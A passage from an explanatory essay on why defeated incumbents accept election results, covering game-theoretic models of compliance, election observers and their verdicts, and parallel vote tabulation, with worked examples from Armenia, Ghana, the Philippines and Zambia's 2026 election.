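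Incumbents who lose are more likely to concede than challengers who lose. This fits a threat of protest, since only an incumbent can provoke a revolt by refusing to leave. But incumbents also lose less often, as Stanford CDDRL's *Presidential Election Concessions* points out, and those most determined to stay may have rigged the count and so never appear among the losers. Candidates are also more likely to concede if the previous loser did. A focal point could produce this pattern, because people learn from each concession what to expect next time. A habit of accepting defeat, largely unrelated to protest, could also produce it, although Little considers the evidence for such a norm weak.

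## Accounts in which losers comply without fear of mass revolt

A defeated incumbent may have good reasons to leave office even if staying would not provoke mass protest. Fighting destroys things the loser wants, life in opposition may be tolerable, and the loser can compete in another election. Theories built on these reasons require the vote count to determine the winner, but not to indicate how many people would resist.

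### Waiting for the next election

In Przeworski's theory, two parties can either fight over the government or take turns in it. Fearon turns this into a small model. Holding office is worth 1 per term, and a party wins each election with probability *p*. If it fights instead, it takes power for good with probability *q*, but the fighting destroys a share *α* of the country's wealth, so office is then worth only 1 − *α*. Elections therefore give the party an average of *p* per term, and fighting gives it (1 − *α*)*q*. The other party compares 1 − *p* with (1 − *α*)(1 − *q*). Both prefer elections if

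(1 − *α*)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*.

Suppose one party controls the army and would win a fight nine times in ten, and fighting would destroy 30 percent of the country's wealth. With *q* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.3, *p* must lie between 0.63 and 0.93, so the stronger party accepts elections only if it wins at least 63 percent of them, while the weaker party needs to win only 7 percent. If fighting destroyed half the country's wealth, *p* could lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95, and the stronger party would accept an even chance of winning elections.

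This condition compares the parties' prospects before the vote, but a party is most tempted to fight just after a defeat, when it gets nothing for the current term. If the stronger party in the first example could seize office at once after losing, and gives the next term a weight of 0.9, it must expect to win 70 percent of future elections to accept defeat.

Przeworski also considers constitutions that limit what the winner can take. If the loser keeps 20 percent of the benefits of office, a party that would win half of all fights will accept defeat if it expects to win at least 28 percent of future elections, compared with 39 percent without the limits. But for the party with the army, the minimum rises from 70 to 80 percent, because it expects to win most elections and so loses more from the limits than it gains.

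Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, find a similar trade-off. The more likely incumbents are to win, the smaller the policy changes at stake must be if everyone is to respect the result. An opposition that will probably lose again can still tolerate waiting if it suffers little in the meantime. Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, gives the example of Americans who thought the 2000 election a disaster. They could look forward to 2004 and, after losing again, to 2008, when Barack Obama won.

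In a 1999 essay, Przeworski reported that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. These findings are some evidence that losers comply because they hope to return to office. However, a ruling party might hold two-thirds of the seats because it has already begun to dismantle democracy, in which case its dominance would be a result of the collapse.

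### Would a coin do as well?

The election in this model is only a lottery, and Fearon objects that a weighted coin would work better. If the party with the army has an even chance of winning the election, it fights, because it needs at least a 63 percent chance to comply. A coin that gave it office 78 percent of the time would leave each party 15 points better off than war. If the parties dislike risk, they would do even better by letting one of them govern permanently and splitting the benefits 78–22 every term.

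Przeworski replies that no contract can cover every case, and whoever governs will decide the cases it leaves out. For example, two evenly matched parties might agree to share revenue equally while one of them governs permanently. The contract has no rule for who will command a new border force, so the ruler fills it with friends, and the ruler's chance of winning a fight rises from 50 to 70 percent. If fighting destroys 30 percent of the country's wealth, the amount the other party can expect from a fight falls from 35 to 21 percent of the original total. The ruler can then cut the other party's share of revenue and still avoid a war. Przeworski's solution is for the parties to settle what they can in advance and take turns deciding the rest.

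Fearon objects that elections would be "bizarrely elaborate" if all they did was randomise. Przeworski's reply explains why parties would take turns, but they could do that by tossing a coin. When he asks what difference voting makes, he appeals to "flexing muscles", which reintroduces the information about resistance that the lottery left out. Fearon's objection, however, is mainly about why anyone would adopt elections. Parties that already have them might still obey the results because they expect another turn.

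### Rivals within an elite

Bidner and colleagues answer the coin-toss objection differently. They note that many countries hold competitive elections but have a harassed press, weak courts and few civil liberties. They argue that citizens too weak to protect a newspaper are probably also too weak to force out a president. In their account, the danger to the president comes from other members of the elite, who might attempt a coup.

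In their 2014 version, a leader keeps some of the benefits of office, such as prestige, and can share the rest, such as money and jobs, with a rival. Each year the leader offers the rival a payment, and the rival decides whether to attempt a coup, in which one of them will die. If there is no coup, citizens vote and the leader chooses whether to obey the result. The citizens cannot remove anyone from office, but they dislike leaders who ignore elections and will never vote for them again.

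Suppose office is worth 100 a year, a coup succeeds 60 percent of the time, and incumbents win half of all elections. Each politician also has a one-in-ten chance each year of dying from causes unrelated to coups. A leader who steps down after a defeat can expect about 450 from then on. A leader who stays must pay the rival about 16 a year to prevent a coup. If the leader can pay only 10, the rival attempts a coup every year and staying is worth about 156, so the leader steps down. A leader who can pay up to 20 stays, because paying off the rival leaves 84 a year for life, worth about 840.

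Bidner and colleagues propose a model in which leaders obey election results only if they can't afford to buy off their rivals. They use the model to explain why countries with a lot of oil tend to be autocracies.

If a coin toss replaced the voters, a leader who lost could stay for another year and then offer to resume the old arrangement. The rival would agree, because agreeing yields 450 and attempting a coup yields only 297. The leader can foresee this and so has no reason to respect the toss. When voters decide, the rival wouldn't believe this offer, because a leader who is sure to lose every future election has no reason to obey one. The rival's threat of a coup is therefore credible, even though the citizens do nothing except vote.

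This depends on voters not forgiving a leader who ignores a defeat. In Bidner and colleagues' model, a very slight dislike of such leaders is enough, because citizens are otherwise indifferent between the candidates. But real voters have party loyalties, and Graham and Svolik's American respondents mostly stuck with their own side's undemocratic candidates. A leader with supporters like that could ignore one defeat and still hope to win later elections, so the offer to resume them would be believable again.

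The model also reverses one of Fearon's predictions. In his 2011 article, incumbents are more willing to leave office if incumbents are generally unlikely to win elections, because a defeated party can expect to return soon. In Bidner and colleagues' model, an incumbency advantage can help elections survive. It makes the presidency more valuable to anyone who seizes it, so a leader who ignores a defeat has to pay more to prevent a coup. If incumbents win 80 percent of elections instead of 50, the payment in the example rises from 16 to about 27.

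Countries with competitive elections but few other features of democracy seem to be common and fairly durable. Bidner and colleagues find that they keep this system for nine years on average, and are about twice as likely to stop holding competitive elections as to become full democracies. They also find that strikes, demonstrations and revolts were only slightly more common before countries became democratic than afterwards, though they acknowledge the Arab Spring of 2011 as a counterexample. This evidence is mostly about how elections begin, so we can learn little from it about why losers accept the results. Weak civil liberties also don't prove that citizens are powerless, since people who can't coordinate against gradual pressure on a newspaper may still be able to coordinate against a president who ignores a defeat.

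### When the loser controls the army

Fearon himself considers a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. The winners could offer it money to leave, but once they hold office they may have no reason to keep paying. Fearon shows that a party system in which losers can return to office can solve this problem, though it gives voters less control over the government.

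The example of the citizen who can't tell theft from bad luck helps show why. In that example, the government received 1,000 a year and lost office after every bad year, which happened one year in five. If defeated governments never return, the citizen can demand 720 in each year. Now suppose there are two parties, and they swap places whenever the governing party loses office. Losing office is a milder punishment because the defeated party can return, so the governing party needs to keep about 390 a year to have a reason not to steal everything. The citizen can then demand only 610, and the average amount the citizen receives each year falls from 576 to about 488.

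A defeated party may return to office later, so its prospects in opposition are worth about 64 percent of what they would be in office. If winning a fight would put it back in office under the same rules, it would leave peacefully whenever its chance of winning was below 64 percent, even if fighting destroyed nothing. But if victory would let it abolish elections and keep all 1,000 every year, it would leave only if its chance of winning was below about 15 percent. The prospect of returning is therefore a good reason to leave only if a faction that won a fight would still have to share power, or if the fight would be very destructive.

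Fearon and Francois (2021) describe another way to reassure such a faction. In transitions that rulers start themselves, the old elite often keeps control of sources of income that the opposition can't seize by changing the law, so it doesn't have to trust the new government to send promised payments. They argue that constitutional vetoes are not enough protection on their own. As the military's ability to stage a coup declines, democracy may become secure, but clear signs that this is happening can provoke the old elite to try to retake power.

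### The cost of fighting

A loser might leave even with no hope of returning, if office is not worth a fight. *Vote or Fight?* (Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga 2021) assumes that parties care only about the current term. Each party compares the value of office with the cost of soldiers and the damage the other side would do. Incumbents have an advantage in fighting, so they are more willing to fight than the opposition. If both are willing, they fight. If only the incumbent is willing, the opposition concedes and the incumbent rules without a meaningful vote. If neither is willing, they hold an election and the loser accepts the result.

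The damage from war depends on how productive the country is. Levine and colleagues treat a poor country as one that takes longer to produce the same output, and war as adding to that time. Suppose the richest country takes one hour to produce something, a poor one takes five, and a war adds half an hour in each. The rich country loses a third of its output and the poor one loses an eleventh. Levine and colleagues also assume that office is worth the same share of national income everywhere, so fighting is more worthwhile in the poor country.

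They test this with data on 215 countries since 1815, divided into five-year periods. They estimate that the chance of a civil war, coup or coup attempt in such a period is about 4 percent in the richest countries, 14 percent in countries with a fifth of the leading country's income, and 22 percent in very poor ones. They then use these estimates to predict where power will change hands by voting. The predictions are very close for the richest countries but overestimate voting in middle-income ones. Among countries with about a third of the leading country's income, the model predicts no voting in 49 percent of periods, and the actual figure is 67 percent. The predictions underestimate voting in the poorest countries, where the model predicts none but about one period in ten has it.

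Levine and colleagues estimate that 100 dollars spent on soldiers does about 2,000 dollars of damage. If that is right, fighting over office is nearly always a terrible bargain, and they conclude that parties fight when they are too optimistic about the damage. They inferred the estimate from the income level at which their fitted line gives an even chance of fighting, which is 1/129 of the leading country's income. No country in their data is that poor, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

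The study also can't show that mass revolt is unnecessary. Ideally, it would have counted general strikes and widespread protests as fighting, but suitable data weren't available. Its model also assumes that an opposition that challenges the incumbent will fight if it doesn't get a credible election, which the study describes as a simplified version of Fearon's threat of rebellion.

### Citizens who are satisfied with elections

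Other explanations start from citizens' satisfaction with elections. In *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland argue that democracies are more stable when citizens have good public information about the economy. Voters with poor information judge governments by their own luck, so they often re-elect bad governments and remove good ones. With better information, they make fewer of these mistakes and have less reason to protest or support a coup.

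Suppose published statistics suggest that a competent government should win 60 percent of the vote, but the incumbent wins only 51 percent. Each citizen can infer that many others had worse experiences than the statistics implied, and that voters have probably just re-elected a bad government. Because it is too late to vote the government out, some may protest. Transparency makes such protests less likely because fewer bad governments win.

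Hollyer and colleagues measure transparency by how much economic data a government reports to the World Bank. More transparent democracies were less likely to collapse and more often removed their leaders by constitutional means, though a state that can collect good statistics probably has other strengths too. The theory is better at explaining why citizens tolerate winners than why losers leave office. It fits only partly with the other accounts in this section, because protest is still the threat in its model and citizens still learn something from the size of the vote.

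### Observations that could favour these accounts

If officials announced the winner but kept the vote totals secret, and everyone believed them, the parties in Przeworski's lottery and the rivals in Bidner and colleagues' model would behave exactly as before. People who use votes to estimate fighting strength or an incumbent's popularity would lose most of the information they need. But the citizens in Weingast's and Fearon's models would still know when to revolt, so evidence that the totals don't matter would count against only some of the signalling accounts.

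Heavy defeats offer a better test of the lottery account. If vote totals indicate how many people would fight for each side, a party that loses 70–30 should be more willing to leave office than one that loses 51–49. If losers leave because they expect to return, the party that loses 51–49 should often be more willing, because it has a much better chance at the next election. Researchers would need to compare incumbents with similar control over the army and account for the possibility that those who lost heavily were too weak to rig the vote.

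Another useful test would compare incumbents who face similar publics but have different prospects after leaving office. If losers comply because they can wait for a later election, a party that expects the winners to ban it, or a president who expects to go to prison, should be less willing to leave. Little and colleagues would predict this too, since leaving is worth less to such incumbents, so the finding would support the rival accounts only if the likely size of protests made little difference to whether incumbents left.

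The clearest support for these accounts would come from countries where citizens can barely organise. If incumbents there regularly accept defeat, and other members of the elite overthrow those who refuse without large protests beforehand, fear of mass revolt is probably not why incumbents comply. Cases where large protests led soldiers to desert the incumbent would be much harder to count for or against these accounts, because both the crowd and the elite would have played a part.

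## Election observers and the problem of disputed fraud

Citizens find it harder to resist a padded vote count than a cancelled election, because not everyone sees the fraud. If the incumbent adds a few thousand votes in several districts, some citizens hear about it, others don't, and those who do can't tell how many others know. Fearon calls this kind of subtle fraud the potential "Achilles' Heel" of his theory.

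He observes that democracies commonly turn into dictatorships in steps, none big enough to be a clear signal for revolt. The government accuses an opposition leader of a crime, buys a television station and fills the electoral commission with supporters. It may then pad the count in certain places, but not by so much that everyone can see it would otherwise have lost. His example in 2006 was Vladimir Putin's Russia.

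### Sixty witnesses who stay home

In the earlier example of 100 citizens, a revolt needs 40 people, and each citizen joins only if they think the chance of success is above three in five. The incumbent now claims a narrow victory. Fraud was either widespread, in which case 60 citizens have seen evidence of it, or local, in which case only 20 have. Before the vote, everyone put the chance of widespread fraud at one in four.

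A citizen who sees an official stuffing a ballot box should raise that estimate, because people are three times as likely to see such things when fraud is widespread. The new estimate is

(1/4 × 60) / (1/4 × 60 + 3/4 × 20) = 1/2.

Even if this citizen expects every other witness to join a revolt, the revolt has only an even chance of drawing enough people. The citizen needs at least a three-in-five chance to join, and so stays home. If fraud was in fact widespread, 60 people make the same calculation and the incumbent survives, although a revolt by 40 of them would have succeeded. Telling one of them the truth in private wouldn't help, because that person would still expect the other 59 to stay home.

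Now suppose that observers visit polling stations and publish a verdict. Everyone knows that they condemn 80 percent of elections with widespread fraud and 10 percent of those with only local fraud. A condemnation raises each witness's estimate of the probability that fraud was widespread from 1/2 to 8/9, and each knows that the other witnesses have heard it too, so a revolt is now an equilibrium. In Little and colleagues' model, a report of fraud changes what people think of the incumbent's popularity. Here the witnesses already dislike what they saw, and they learn from the report that many others probably saw fraud too.

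Fearon therefore expects election monitors to help democracies survive if they send clear public signals about blatant fraud. He credits domestic and foreign monitors with prompting Ukraine's protests of 2004–05. But he repeats a warning from Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy aid, that monitors have multiplied and often send confused signals, and that calling an election "free and fair" takes a good deal of judgement.

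### Why an honest incumbent might want observers

*Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Hyde and Marinov 2014, *International Organization*) begins with the incumbent's incentive to cheat. Where democracy is not yet established, an opposition that loses is likely to allege fraud whether or not any took place, so citizens learn little from the accusation. An honest winner therefore faces much the same protests as one who cheated, and incumbents have little reason to give up the votes that fraud would add.

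In an invented example of this effect, holding office is worth 10. An honest incumbent wins half the time, and one who cheats wins 80 percent of the time. Without observers, the opposition alleges fraud after every defeat, and the protest that follows reduces the winner's payoff by 2. The incumbent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from cheating and 0.5 × 8 = 4 from honesty.

Suppose observers arrive who condemn 80 percent of dishonest victories and 10 percent of honest ones. Citizens protest much harder after a condemned victory, which costs the winner 8, and ignore the opposition's complaints after a victory that the observers accept. The payoffs become

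cheating: 0.8 × (10 − 0.8 × 8) = 2.88

honesty: 0.5 × (10 − 0.1 × 8) = 4.6.

With observers present, the incumbent now does better by being honest than by cheating. An honest incumbent also does better than before the observers came, because they have discredited what Hyde and Marinov call "sore loser" protests. Hyde and Marinov's argument implies more protest after real fraud and less after clean elections. It also requires fairly competent observers. In the example, the incumbent does better by cheating if observers catch fewer than about 53 percent of cheats.

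If observers deterred all fraud, every condemnation would be a mistake, and citizens who realised this might start to ignore condemnations. For condemnations to keep deterring fraud, either a few incumbents must still cheat, or citizens must punish a condemned winner even though he was probably honest. The citizen in Fearon's third model behaves similarly, revolting after every bad year.

In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) consider the earlier evidence that observers' criticism leads to protest somewhat limited, since much of it came from Africa or from a few well-known Western missions. They examined 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012, using media reports of verdicts from a much wider range of organisations. Criticism was followed by more "contentious events", a category that includes protests and violence. Observers presumably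 criticise the worst elections, which would provoke some protest anyway, so their criticism may not have caused all of the increase. The prediction about clean elections is even harder to test, because people have less to protest about after a clean election even without observers.

### What observers did to the vote in Armenia

Observers may also prevent fraud just by visiting polling stations. *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2007) tested this with Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The observers came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Staff gave each team a list of polling stations, drawn up without knowing how people at any of them were likely to vote, so the listed stations should have resembled the rest, much as if they had been chosen at random.

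In the first round, Kocharian won about 54 percent of the vote at stations without observers and 48 percent at stations with them. Hyde puts the gap at 5.8 points. Observers reached 42 percent of stations, so they lowered his national share by about 0.42 × 5.8 = 2.4 points. His official share was 49.48 percent, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff, so he would probably have won outright without observers.

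Geography could explain some of the gap, since the lists did favour the capital, where observers visited about 70 percent of stations and Kocharian may have been less popular. But the gap only shrinks to 5.5 points after allowing for whether a station was urban or near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region he came from. According to the *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, the gap might not reflect fraud, since the presence of observers could have influenced the election indirectly. Something like this seems to have happened in Indonesia in 2004, when the Carter Center, an American organisation, assigned observers at random in a presidential runoff that few people expected anyone to steal. The incumbent did better where they went, perhaps because officials followed the rules more closely. In Armenia, though, observers saw people stuffing ballot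 boxes, so it is more likely that their presence deterred fraud.

Observers can also push fraud to other places. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, randomly assigned domestic observers to voter registration centres before Ghana's 2008 election. Officials had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Within constituencies that had observers, the increase in registrations was about one-sixth smaller in the areas they visited than in those they didn't. But some of these registrations seem to have moved to nearby centres, which would fit with party agents phoning each other and redirecting buses of people to register there.

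Displacement makes observers look more effective than they are, because it adds fraud to the stations used for comparison. Suppose half the fraud that observers prevented in Armenia moved to unobserved stations. Observers would then have needed to remove only about 4.3 points at the stations they visited to produce a gap of 5.8 points, and the net national effect would have been 0.9 points instead of 2.4. That would still have been enough to force the runoff, but the effect would have been too small if more than about two-thirds of the fraud had moved.

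Cheats probably found it harder to move fraud away from observers in Armenia than in Ghana, because they had one election day rather than 13 days of registration and the OSCE didn't announce its routes. Over several elections, however, cheats can change their methods. The *2012 Parliamentary Election Report* on Armenia describes bribery and intimidation increasing outside polling stations to make up for less ballot stuffing inside them. This may suit an incumbent, because a stuffed ballot box is easy to photograph, whereas a bribed voter casts a real ballot that officials count correctly.

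### Lenient verdicts and hasty ones

Election observers have sponsors with their own interests. Kavakli and Kuhn argue in *Dangerous Contenders* that monitors are more likely to overlook fraud against groups their sponsors consider dangerous, such as Islamic opposition parties after the Cold War. Research that Morrison and colleagues cite also finds that Western monitors gloss over malpractice in countries at risk of civil war. According to The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018), an analysis of more than 600 elections in 138 countries found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere.

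If citizens know that observers are lenient, they can still learn a lot from a condemnation. Suppose observers condemn only 40 percent of dishonest victories but just 2 percent of honest ones. Their condemnation is then twenty times as likely after fraud as after an honest win, compared with eight times for the stricter observers above, so it is strong evidence of fraud. Their praise is only weak evidence of honesty. Leniency does more harm by weakening the incumbent's incentive to be honest, since a 40 percent risk of exposure is too low to deter fraud in the example.

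Observers can also err in the other direction, and a public signal can coordinate a revolt even if it is wrong. After Bolivia's 2019 election, the Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in the count. Later analyses questioned its claims, but according to *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt 2026), its verdict had by then helped the opposition discredit President Evo Morales and contributed to his removal.

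### Missions that contradict each other

Incumbents who can't be sure of a lenient verdict from one group of election observers can invite another group to give one. Daxecker and Schneider's *Election Monitoring* recounts that three missions observed Kazakhstan's 2004 parliamentary election. The Council of Europe and the OSCE both alleged serious irregularities, but the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of post-Soviet countries, came to a quite different conclusion. *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, published by E-International Relations, reports that CIS observers usually claim to follow the OSCE's methods.

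In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) define low-quality monitors, which other writers call "zombie" monitors, as those neither willing nor able to report fraud. In a dataset of 141 monitoring organisations, these monitors attended about 23 percent of elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020, when they observed about as many elections as high-quality monitors. Russia is their main backer, and countries with closer ties to Russia are more likely to host them. Not every host is trying to hide something. South Africa, for example, is a democracy but has received low-quality monitors from its regional organisation, whose member states don't let the organisation publish final reports from its missions.

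Citizens may have to choose between conflicting observer reports, as after Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition, while the CIS concluded in a 10-page report that the election was competitive, open and free. Observers from established institutions can also disagree. Marin (2013), in *Election monitoring faces credibility crisis*, reports that the OSCE's professional observers and a group of elected European officials reached opposite conclusions about Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election.

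Morrison and colleagues estimate that since 2000, missions have contradicted each other in 55 percent of the elections that at least one of them criticised. Their statistical model predicts about 12 contentious events after an election that all missions criticise and fewer than two when the verdicts conflict. If rival missions reduced the incumbent's loss from protest in the earlier example by the same proportion, from 8 to about 1.3, cheating would be worth 7.1 and honesty 4.9. Incumbents who collect friendly missions may also be better at repression, which would reduce protest too. Morrison and colleagues tried several ways to account for such differences, and they ran a survey experiment in Turkey that avoids the problem by assigning the verdicts at random. People who read conflicting verdicts viewed the election more favourably and were less supportive of protest than people who read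 only criticism.

Özkaraca and Pratt found otherwise when they described a hypothetical disputed election to about 1,000 Kenyans. A critical report from observers substantially lowered people's opinion of the election, and neither a government attack on the observers nor praise from a zombie monitor raised it again. Kenyans may know more about disputed elections than most people do. The same tactics worked better on about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials, who became more willing to believe in the election and less inclined to punish the government, for instance by suspending aid.

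The Kenyan result is encouraging, but a friendly mission can prevent a revolt without persuading anyone. All 60 witnesses in the earlier example have heard the serious observers condemn the election. If a rival mission fools 21 of them, only 39 are left, one too few for a revolt. But if each witness believes the mission has fooled 21 of the others, all 60 stay home, even if it has fooled nobody. Witnesses would have some reason to believe this. Morrison and colleagues cite a study of African countries in which few citizens knew particular missions by name, and many confused observers with the officials running the election. To measure the effect of such beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they think their neighbours believe.

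Serious monitors can respond by publishing evidence that is harder to imitate than a verdict. Sunn Bush and colleagues note that such monitors already use techniques such as parallel vote tabulation, which independently estimates the result from a sample of polling stations. A mission that stayed at its hotel on election day can still call the election "open and free", but it can't easily produce a competing estimate.

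### Violence after a critical verdict

A negative verdict from election observers can help people resist, but it can also get them killed. Morrison and colleagues list Kenya's 2007 election among those where observers' condemnation spurred large protests, and they cite several studies that link negative verdicts to violence. Some of this link probably reflects the elections themselves, since a government that steals an election brazenly may be ready to shoot at protesters whether or not foreign observers criticize it.

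Observers could stay quiet about fraud when they fear bloodshed, and research on countries at risk of civil war suggests that some do. But incumbents would notice this leniency, which would give them less reason to be honest and some reason to make their countries look dangerous. The counterargument is that the deaths would come within days, while any deterrence would come in later elections, perhaps in other countries. Morrison and colleagues allow that the calm produced by conflicting verdicts may be welcome in the short term, though they expect it to help authoritarian governments survive. Observers who have seen fraud and must soon issue a statement can't resolve this trade-off using a theory of self-enforcing democracy.

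## Parallel vote counts and what they can prove

Election observers can estimate the result themselves from a sample of polling stations, a method called parallel vote tabulation or a quick count. It works best against officials who change the numbers after polling stations have finished counting. Station staff usually count the ballots in front of party agents and post the result outside, so observers can copy it down and compare it with the figures officials announce later.

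### From a list of stations to an estimate

The organisers of a parallel count first need a complete list of polling stations. The National Democratic Institute, based in the United States, has helped citizen groups run more than 180 parallel counts since 1988. Its *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* explains how to draw the sample, using Peru's 2001 presidential election as an example. Peru had 90,780 polling stations and the organisers wanted 1,020, or one in 89. They could shuffle the list, draw a number from 1 to 89 out of a hat and, if it was 54, take the 54th station and every 89th station after that. If observers went to the nearest stations instead, they would probably visit too many in towns, which often vote differently from villages.

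For Zambia's presidential election of 13 August 2026, the Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG 2026) sent trained observers to 1,500 polling stations. They arrived at 5:30 in the morning and stayed until officials had counted the ballots and posted the result. They didn't handle the ballots or ask anyone how they had voted. WFD's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) also treats watching the voting all day as part of the method. Observers need to watch the voting because an accurate copy of the count is of little use if someone stuffed the ballot box earlier in the day.

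Observers then report the count and how election day went, as NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data* describes. In Zambia's 2016 election, CCMG observers sent coded text messages (CCMG 2016). Analysts add up the votes, work out the margin of error, compare their estimate with the official result and publish both.

### How accurate the estimate is

Accuracy depends mainly on how many stations are in the sample and how much they differ from each other. Suppose the incumbent's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of stations are within 15 points of the average. If stations are of similar size, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the true result, is

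15 / √1,500 ≈ 0.39 points.

About 95 samples in 100 will give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With a standard error of 0.39 points, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.39, or about 0.76 points. If the estimate is 46 percent and officials announce 52, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap.

The margin of error should be calculated from the number of stations, because the observers sampled stations rather than individual voters, and people who vote at the same station are neighbours who tend to vote alike. If everyone in each village voted the same way, 300 votes from one village would contain no more information than a single vote. If 300 people voted at each of the 1,500 stations, treating the 450,000 votes as a random sample of voters would give a margin of only 0.15 points, which is too small.

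The Peruvian organisers made this mistake in their plan. They calculated that 163,185 voters would give a margin of 0.32 points at the stricter 99 percent level, then divided by 160 voters per station to get 1,020 stations. That would be right if Peru had assigned voters to stations at random, because results would then vary by only about 4 points between stations. With a spread of 15 points, the margin would be about 1.2 points, nearly four times as large. NDI's chapter says that the margin for stations is larger than the one for voters, but it puts the real figure somewhere between the two.

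A parallel count can't settle a very close race. If the estimate is 50.5 percent for the challenger, with a margin of error of 0.76 percentage points, the true share could be from 49.7 to 51.3 percent. The organisers would need to sample about 3,500 polling stations to cut the margin to half a point. If the true result were 50.1 to 49.9, they would need most of the stations in a country the size of Zambia, which has 13,529.

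Missing reports can make an estimate less accurate than a small sample would. According to NDI, groups using the method for the first time receive about 75 percent of their data within roughly three hours, and most of the gaps are in remote areas. Having 1,125 stations instead of 1,500 raises the margin of error only from 0.76 to 0.88 points. But if the incumbent's share is 10 points higher at the missing stations than at the rest, the estimate of that share will be 2.5 points too low, and the published margin does not include this error. CCMG avoided the problem in 2026 by getting results from 1,491 of its 1,500 stations.

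### Fraud that a parallel count can't detect

An accurate parallel count can match the official result of a crooked election, because false names on the voter roll, threats against voters and ballots stuffed before the count affect the posted counts as well as the official result. Observers may notice the stuffing, but not a threat made a week earlier. A parallel count can't detect vote-buying either. According to Premium Times' *#EkitiDecides2026* (2026), vote-buying alarmed observers of the June 2026 election in Nigeria's Ekiti State, though they praised the machines that check voters' identity.

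Exit polls depend on people saying honestly how they voted, but those who fear the government may say they voted for it. A parallel count avoids this problem because it uses the official count of the ballots.

A party or citizens' group can also try to collect the tally sheet, the signed record of the count, from every polling station, as Venezuela's opposition did in 2024. A complete set has no sampling error, so it can settle even a very close race. But collecting them all takes a huge number of people, and any missing sheets are unlikely to be a random selection.

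The best-known early parallel count was of this kind. For the Philippines' presidential election of February 1986, a citizens' group called NAMFREL recruited around half a million volunteers and tried to get the results from every precinct. Its count, with returns from about 70 percent of precincts, put Corazon Aquino more than half a million votes ahead of the incumbent, Ferdinand Marcos. The official count put Marcos ahead by about 1.5 million. For both figures to be right, Marcos would have needed roughly 70 percent of the votes in the missing precincts. That was unlikely but possible, since he had regional strongholds. A much smaller random sample would have left less room for argument. But some of the government's computer operators had also walked out of the official count, complaining that the published totals didn't match their figures. Later that month part of the army mutinied,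 crowds protected the mutineers and Marcos fled.

Parallel counts can also support an official result that the losers find hard to believe. In Bulgaria in 1990, a parallel count agreed with the official result, a victory for the former communists. ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, mentions Bulgaria along with Paraguay in 1989. It also describes Haiti in 1990, where the official count was very slow and about a quarter of the votes were never counted. The United Nations and the Organization of American States had designed a sample of 1 percent of the votes only to find out whether a second round was necessary, but it in effect replaced the official count.

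### Zambia in August 2026

CCMG's count in Zambia confirmed who had won but contradicted the totals:

| | CCMG estimate (%) | Official result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 |
| Hakainde Hichilema (incumbent) | 56.0 ± 1.7 | 60.5 |
| Brian Mundubile | 42.3 ± 1.7 | 37.9 |

Hichilema's official share is 4.5 points above the estimate, more than two and a half times the margin of error. The gap in turnout amounts to about 330,000 ballots.

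The margin of 1.7 points is wider than the 0.76 in the earlier example because vote shares vary so much between Zambian polling stations. A margin of 1.7 implies a spread of roughly 25 to 34 points across stations, depending on the confidence level. At Nameto Basic School, the posted count was 645 votes for Hichilema's party and 2 for Mundubile's, while CCMG estimated that Mundubile won 64 percent in Lusangazi Central constituency.

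CCMG traced the gap to 30 of the 226 constituencies. In Solwezi North, official turnout was 93 percent and the estimate was 46, plus or minus 4. Local estimates are much rougher than the national one, because a sample of 1,500 stations contains only six or seven per constituency on average. But a difference of 47 points is far outside the margin of error.

CCMG also obtained the tally centres' records for four constituencies, which included 24 of its sampled stations. All the figures matched at 13 of these stations. At 10 others, the tally centre had recorded more votes for Hichilema than the station had posted, 178 more on average, while the other candidates' votes were unchanged. At Fungulwe Primary School, his total rose from 407 to 808. At the remaining station, Mundubile gained 10 votes.

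In Mongu Central, one of the four constituencies, the figures matched at all nine sampled stations, but official turnout was 90 percent against an estimate of 56 percent. Whoever added votes there may have avoided stations where CCMG's observers had copied the count. That would have done little to hide the added votes, because the estimate would stay accurate while votes added elsewhere raised official turnout above it.

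A second group of monitors, from Transparency International Zambia, found a much smaller gap. *TI-Z Statement on the 2026 General Elections* (2026) reports that official results differed from those the monitors had documented by about 1.1 percent overall, though it flagged 32 constituencies for irregularities such as unsealed ballot boxes. CCMG's estimate is better evidence of what the stations counted, because Transparency International Zambia had 203 monitors and didn't use a representative sample of stations. If its monitors took their figures mainly from constituency tally centres, they would also have recorded many of the added votes as genuine.

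Africa Confidential's *HH's poll overkill threatens legitimacy* (2026) reports a growing consensus that the ruling party panicked during the count because it feared missing the two-thirds parliamentary majority needed to change the constitution. That fear would explain why anyone padded a presidential vote that Hichilema was already winning. The padding may also have affected the parliamentary result directly, because parties receive 40 of the seats in proportion to their presidential votes.

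### Photographing tally sheets in Afghanistan

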